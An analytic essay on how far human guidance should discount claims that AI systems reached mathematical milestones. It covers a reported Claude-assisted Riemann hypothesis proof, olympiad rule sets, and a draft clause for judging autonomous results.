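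The row on novelty needs some background. Hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a separate draft proof by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had worked without AI. Williams reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Masullo had shared his work with other mathematicians months earlier. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo himself says the draft is far from ready and has many problems.

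**Result:** proof of the Riemann hypothesis, announced on 20 November 2026

| Stage | What people did | What AI did | What to ask Alpöge or Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Riemann posed it in 1859, and Alpöge decided to attempt it | Nothing known | Did earlier results from Claude influence the choice? |
| Exact statement | Volunteers had already written and vetted it in Mathlib | Nothing known | – |
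| System | Anthropic built Claude, and volunteers built Lean and Mathlib | Not applicable | Which version of Claude, which scaffold and how much computing? |
| Ideas | Alpöge chose two ideas to combine and a setting for them | Claude proposed many steps, including the number of theta lifts | Who first suggested each main idea? |
| Steering | Alpöge guided the work | Claude did more of the work near the end | Can outsiders see the prompts and outputs? |
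| Selection | Alpöge decided what to announce | Nothing known | How many attempts failed, and on which other problems? |
| Formal proof | Alpöge released the Lean code | Almost certainly wrote most of its 17 million lines | How much did people write or correct? |
| Checking the proof | Dozens of volunteers compiled the code, and several checking programs accepted the proof | Claude Code helped one volunteer run his checks | – |
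| Matching the headline | Volunteers isolated the official statement, and two programs matched the theorem to it | Nothing known | – |
| Novelty | Mathematicians knew of no earlier accepted proof; Masullo's draft is separate and unfinished | Nothing known | Which ideas come from earlier papers or other AI results? |
| Write-up | Alpöge released a four-page note and plans a fuller account | Helped draft more than 250,000 unpublished pages | When will specialists have a readable proof? |
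| Responsibility and interests | Alpöge answers for the result and works for Anthropic | Not applicable | What part did other Anthropic employees play? |
| Formal recognition | The Clay Institute requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance | Not applicable | Where will the proof be published? |

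## How much human help should lower a milestone claim

Even with a full record of who did what, readers still have to decide how much to discount the machine's achievement for the human work. The right discount depends on what they want to know, and the Riemann proof deserves at least four different discounts.

### Four questions about one proof

Someone who wants to know what Claude can do alone should discount the proof heavily, because Alpöge chose the two ideas and the setting where they worked, and nobody has shown that Claude would have found them.

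The head of a research group wants to know what a team with Claude can do. If the group includes somebody like Alpöge, the human help is no reason to lower the claim. Almost no group does, so most should lower it nearly as much as they would if they were judging what Claude can do alone.

A forecaster cares about how soon software will do Alpöge's part. The proof is an early sign of what machines will do unaided if that takes two years, but if it takes twenty, the proof is much stronger evidence of Alpöge's ability than of the software's.

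The remaining question is who deserves the credit, and a percentage does little to answer it. Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture, another Millennium problem, and turned down the $1 million prize. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), he objected that Richard Hamilton, whose work he considered important to his own, would not share it. Perelman thought Hamilton deserved more credit, but nobody concludes from this that he was a weaker mathematician than he seemed. Charles Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that the heroes of the Navier–Stokes story are Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, who took no part in OpenAI's run. They can likewise deserve most of the credit without lowering anyone's estimate of what the agents did.

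### A method for the first three

Let p be the chance of success with the human step, and q the chance with the same model and computing power but without it. The ratio r = q/p is the main thing to estimate. The discount on what the machine can do alone is

1 − r

The best evidence for r is a run without the human step. The next best is a program that did the same job alongside the people, as DeepMind's automatic translator did in 2024. If neither exists, one can use the model's results on similar problems without guidance, which FrontierMath Erdős measures. r can exceed 1, because human involvement can make the result worse. Experts suggested stopping Pharos an hour before it found its proof. If it had been stopped, the failure would have made the machine look weaker than it was.

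For teams, it also matters how many of them could get the same help at a price they would pay. Let s be the share that could, among teams with the same model and budget. A team that can get the help has the full chance of success, and a team that can't has r times that chance. On average the discount is

(1 − s)(1 − r)

The cost of human help affects s. Hiring a Lean expert for two days at $150 an hour costs $2,400, which is little money for an AI company, so s is close to 1 for translation. A person with Alpöge's knowledge of number theory may not be available to hire at any price.

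The forecaster needs one more number, T, the time it takes software to take over half of all steps of a similar kind. If this happens at a steady rate, the share still left to people after t years is 2^(−t/T). The discount on what the machine will be able to do alone by then is

(1 − r) × 2^(−t/T)

It is hard to estimate how long a given kind of human help will remain useful, because past cases differ so much. The leading companies translated olympiad problems by hand for about a year, while a human partner remained useful in chess for ten to twenty years after Deep Blue. The timeline for searching for earlier solutions may be closer to that of translation. A forum member did this search for Problem #728 in January 2026, and by August, Anthropic reports, Claude was downloading 54 papers to check whether its zeta-function result was already known.

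A list like this will tend to make T look too short, because people notice a human step when software takes it over and pay less attention to the steps that remain. For example, choosing a question worth asking has been a human job throughout, so the average leaves it out because it has no completed lifetime to count.

### Four cases with illustrative numbers

The values of r, s and T in this table are guesses, meant only to show how the method works. The last three columns follow from them.

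| Result | Human step | r | s | T in years | Discount for the machine alone | Discount for a typical team | Discount for the machine alone in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof's three problems | Translating the problems | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 50% | 5% | 25% |
| October 2025 Erdős claim | Solving the problems and publishing the solutions | 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 98% | 0% | 49% |
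| Forced Navier–Stokes proof | Managing the agents, and possibly ideas from unpublished drafts | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1 | 35% | 7% | 18% |
| Riemann proof | Choosing the ideas and setting, and guiding the work | 0.1 | 0.05 | 2 | 90% | 86% | 64% |

The 0.5 for the olympiad comes from the automatic translator's general success rates, which gave it about an even chance of translating all three problems correctly. The discount is smaller if the goal is points rather than a complete set. With success rates of 81% for each algebra problem and 77% for the number theory problem, the expected score is 7 × (0.81 + 0.81 + 0.77), or about 16.7 of the 21 points, a discount of 20%. In hindsight even this is too much, since the translator got all three right on the day. The 25% for a year later was also too high, because the 2025 systems at the top companies needed no translation.

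**The Erdős claim.** The announcement was false, and discounting it for human help doesn't make it true. Aletheia's results can still be used to estimate how GPT-5 would have done without the published solutions. Aletheia answered the intended question for 1.9% of the 700 problems it tried. At that rate, GPT-5 would have solved about 0.2 of the ten, though the real figure may be somewhat higher because problems with forgotten solutions are often easier. For a team that just wanted the answers, the discount is zero, because anyone can read the papers once GPT-5 has found them.

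**Navier–Stokes.** The reader has to allow for help that may not have happened. Daily Baltic says the mathematicians who coordinated the agents did not contribute as subject experts, so r might be 0.7 if they supplied only management, but 0.2 if Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts influenced the model through training. With these values, a 10% chance of such influence gives an average of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.65. A 50% chance lowers the average to 0.45 and raises the discount for the machine alone from 35% to 55%. Suspicion about the drafts should therefore lower the claim, but only strong suspicion would justify dismissing it.

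The 7% figure for a typical team needs a caveat, because few teams have the model or the money. Quanta Magazine reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the computing cost at several million dollars, while Daily Baltic gives at least $10 million for computing and electricity.

The **Riemann** row is the least certain. The main evidence for a low r is that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August, when nobody guided it. Values from 0.02 to 0.5 seem defensible, which gives a discount of 50% to 98%. Even if r were 0.1, a machine could still find the proof. If the project had a 20% chance of success with Alpöge, Claude would have had a 2% chance without him, and Anthropic can make more than one attempt.

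### The case for a large discount

People who think a result says little about AI usually rely on an argument like this:

1. The machine would have failed without the human step.
2. Few people could have supplied that step.
3. The claim is about the machine, not the team.
4. Therefore, the result shows much less than the claim suggests.

The Riemann proof fits it best. The 2024 olympiad result fits badly because software, or many people working by hand, could have done the translation.

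**Was the human step necessary?** The fact that somebody helped doesn't show that the help was necessary, though people often infer this. In the Pharos runs, the system found essentially the same proof without the experts' notes. Human help was plausibly necessary for the Riemann proof, but the August failure is almost the only evidence for that.

A more general reply is that human discoverers build on others too. Perelman may well have needed Hamilton's work, which few people could have produced. If so, the first two premises are true of Perelman, and his proof was certainly a claim about what he could do, yet it would be absurd to discount his achievement by 90%.

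I think this reply shows that the argument is missing a premise: the human step must have been made for this particular result.

Hamilton published his work for everyone, whereas Alpöge guided one project towards one theorem. If the argument includes this difference as a premise, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers no longer count against OpenAI's agents, but the argument still applies to Alpöge.

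It also doesn't matter much if a machine's proof mostly combines known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that solutions to open problems often do this, and that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to existing methods.

**Was the helper rare?** The helper's rarity matters a great deal to a team that wants to repeat the result, but it is a poor guide to how long the human step will be needed. Chess grandmasters, for example, are rare, but engines eventually made their advice worthless.

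Pointing out that human steps have often been short-lived is a good reply to a forecaster who treats today's help as permanent, but it doesn't answer someone who asks what the machine could do at the time. AlphaProof did not understand English in July 2024, and what Gemini could do in July 2025 doesn't change that.

**Is the claim about the machine?** Defenders of AI complain that critics move the standard after each success. Readers can test this complaint by checking whether anyone stated the standard before the result.

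Marcus's objection to the Riemann proof is fair because its standard was already public. In October 2024, the forecasting site Metaculus had opened the question *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024). It covers the Millennium problems and requires an AI to work without people. Bloom also set his standard openly. He first criticized the Erdős problems as a measure of progress, then published a list of the ones that would impress him.

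It is harder to judge whether De Toffoli and Duede moved the standard. Their requirement that a proof give people insight is an old one, since critics of the four-color proof raised much the same worry in 1976. But their account of proof appeared after the Riemann announcement, and the introduction to their article calls it a "radical new definition".

The people who make claims can also change the standard. Within the same year, they said "AI solved it" both when the human help was Sumner's encouragement and when it was months of expert work.

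### Marcus and Yudkowsky on the Riemann proof

Marcus argues that if artificial general intelligence had arrived, nobody would have needed a mathematician to guide the Riemann proof. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's win over Kasparov, which he calls an amazing use of brute force that did not generalize to much else.

The comparison with Deep Blue is only half right. Chess and Lean both give a clear result, but Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude is a general model that people use for all kinds of work. The stock price is weak evidence because traders had only a weekend to react and a theorem brings in no revenue.

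Marcus also cites the proof's reported length of 250,000 pages as a sign that it is hardly elegant. Alpöge had given that figure for his unpublished draft in ordinary language, but a day after Marcus's post he admitted that it was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the real length as 60,000 pages, which is still too long for the proof to be elegant.

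Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the Riemann hypothesis was the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. One could reasonably ask whether AI had solved earlier famous problems because they happened to suit it, but nobody could say that about a problem named so long before.

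Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything that people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, which is below weapons grade but might soon reach it on the same production line.

His point about selection is strong, but naming a warning sign in advance doesn't settle how much a human can help before it no longer counts. As far as Yudkowsky's remarks show, the people who named the Riemann hypothesis had not agreed on that limit.

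Marcus and Yudkowsky disagree less than their tone suggests. Both think the methods work where there is a reliable test, but they differ over how often one exists. Marcus says such checking is difficult outside mathematics, while Yudkowsky thinks AI research is testable enough. The evidence from this autumn is mixed. A program can measure whether a training script runs faster, but agents did poorly at producing open-ended research.

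They also implicitly disagree about T. The Metaculus question had a median answer of December 2035, though from only 17 forecasters. Suppose a forecaster who accepted that median refuses to count the Riemann proof because Alpöge guided it. If T for that guidance is two years, there is an even chance that software could replace it by late 2028, so the human help cancels only about two of the nine years by which the proof beat the forecast. But if Alpöge's kind of judgment remains useful for ten years, as the human partner in chess did at the least, the date becomes late 2036, and the proof gives no reason to expect independent solutions sooner than the forecast.

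So a person can agree with Marcus that Claude could not have found the proof alone and still share much of Yudkowsky's alarm.

Some people seem to have applied no discount. According to Mowshowitz, real-money traders raised their estimate of the chance that somebody resolves P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% in about a week. He thinks this was an overreaction, but that 5% had been too low.

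### Three sets of olympiad rules

It is much easier to agree on what human help should count before anyone knows who will benefit. The olympiad's three sets of rules treat the same help differently.

The IMO Grand Challenge was a proposal to build an AI that wins a gold medal. People give the AI each problem in Lean, and it must return a proof that Lean's kernel can check within ten minutes. It has the same 4.5 hours per day as the students and no internet access. The developers must release the AI publicly before the first day, so they can't adjust it to the problems. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard described the challenge on the Lean community's chat server as basically an inactive idea, but its rules remain relevant.

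The AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize, a $10 million fund that started in November 2023, by contrast doesn't let people translate the problems for the model. According to AIMO Prize's *About the Prize*, a model must take the problems in the same format as human contestants and write solutions that people can read and grade. Winners must also follow the prize's rules on public sharing. NII's *Fields Model Day with AIMO Winners and Organisers* (2026) reports that more than 4,000 teams took part this year.

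The third set comes from a bet between Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before one of the olympiads up to 2025 would win gold under the Grand Challenge's conditions. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% and objected to the open-source rule, calling it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could hide a real ability.

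Christiano later spelled out his conditions in a comment on *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a question on the prediction site Manifold. The AI could work in Lean or in ordinary language. If people translated a problem, the translation could not include the answer or give a human contestant any meaningful help beyond the original. Nobody could adjust the system after seeing the problems. A company could not enter a hundred systems and report the one that won, but a single system could try a hundred approaches and choose among them by an automated rule.

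| Rules | Can people translate the problems? | Must the system be public? | Did the 2025 gold medals qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO Grand Challenge | Yes, the machine receives Lean | Yes, before the contest | No |
| AI Mathematical Olympiad Prize | No | Yes, before the award | Not without public sharing and an approved competition |
| Christiano–Yudkowsky bet | Yes, if it would not help a human | No | Yes |

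Within a day of DeepMind's announcement, Thaman and Xu (2025) noted in *gdm claims gold medal* that the model was proprietary and had not used Lean, so it did not meet the Grand Challenge's terms. The Manifold question resolved to yes, and a commenter on the original bet reports that Christiano confirmed it.

The bet's test for translations considers only whether a translation would help a human, so it misses choices that help only a machine, such as using the type of number for which Mathlib has more lemmas. As a remedy, Myers (2025) suggests in *IMO 2025 problem statements* that all entrants working from Lean use the same public translation.

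Christiano also decided in advance how much the result would change his mind. A gold would raise his estimate of the chance of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and a silver would not change it. DeepMind's 2024 silver therefore gave him no reason to change his estimate, whether or not the translators' help counted against it. Few people who argue about milestones have made it so easy to check whether they changed their standard.

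### Forecasting questions about proofs

Questions about research mathematics have been less precise. Manifold's *Will an unsolved millenium prize problem be solved by AI* began without a rule on human help. A trader pointed out the wide gray zone between an algorithm working alone and a mathematician using a computer for one step. Another user answered that something like the four-color theorem would not count and that AlphaTensor would. A reply objected that these examples gave no way to judge a new case, and the Riemann proof is one.

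Epoch AI has a little better rule for a set of open problems. It marks a problem as solved by AI if the solution was "primarily AI-generated", and removes the problem if the solution was primarily due to human effort. This works for most results, but people could argue at length over which description fits Alpöge and Claude's result.

*Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?*, also on Manifold, has a proper clause on autonomy. People may design, train and prompt the model but may not add new mathematical insights, and the AI must produce the complete logical argument. The Riemann proof fails because Alpöge supplied two of its ideas. The forced Navier–Stokes proof might pass, but the clause also lets people curate only "publicly available training data". OpenAI has said it can't rule out that Buckmaster and Alpöge's drafts reached the model, in which case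 the proof would fail.

### A draft clause on human input

A clause for a future bet, prize or forecasting question could read as follows:

1. **Statement.** The system receives the official wording of the problem, or a formal version that someone outside the project published before the attempt. Neither may contain the answer or a hint.
2. **Preparation.** People may train the system and give it any published work. If they change the system after it has seen the problem, a new attempt begins, and they must report every attempt.
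3. **Messages.** During an attempt, people may send only messages that someone who knew nothing about the problem could have written.
4. **Choices.** Software decides which approaches to continue, which findings to share between agents and which answer to submit.
5. **Unpublished work.** The developer states whether the system had access to other people's unpublished work on the problem, including through training. If it did, the result counts as assisted. If the developer can't tell, the judge may wait up to a year for evidence and then decides on the balance of probabilities.
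6. **Record.** The developer publishes all prompts and messages within 90 days. Otherwise the result counts as assisted.
7. **Outcome.** A correct result that meets every condition counts as autonomous. Any other correct result counts as assisted.

Sumner's zeta-function run would probably count as autonomous if the published transcripts show that he gave encouragement but no mathematical help. The Riemann proof would count as assisted because of Alpöge's messages. The Navier–Stokes proof would also count as assisted, regardless of what happened to the drafts, because OpenAI's researchers decided where to move the agents. A program could have made that decision, so the label may seem harsh, but the developers could write such a program for their next attempt.

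The 2024 olympiad result would also count as assisted, because DeepMind's own experts translated the problems. Using Myers's public versions instead would have avoided this with no downside.

The label "assisted" alone would put a week of expert guidance in the same category as one decision about where to send agents. A forecasting question could deal with this by paying a fixed share, say half, for any assisted result. A more ambitious question could have a panel estimate r from the published record and pay that fraction. Traders would then be betting on the size of the discount as well as on the proof.
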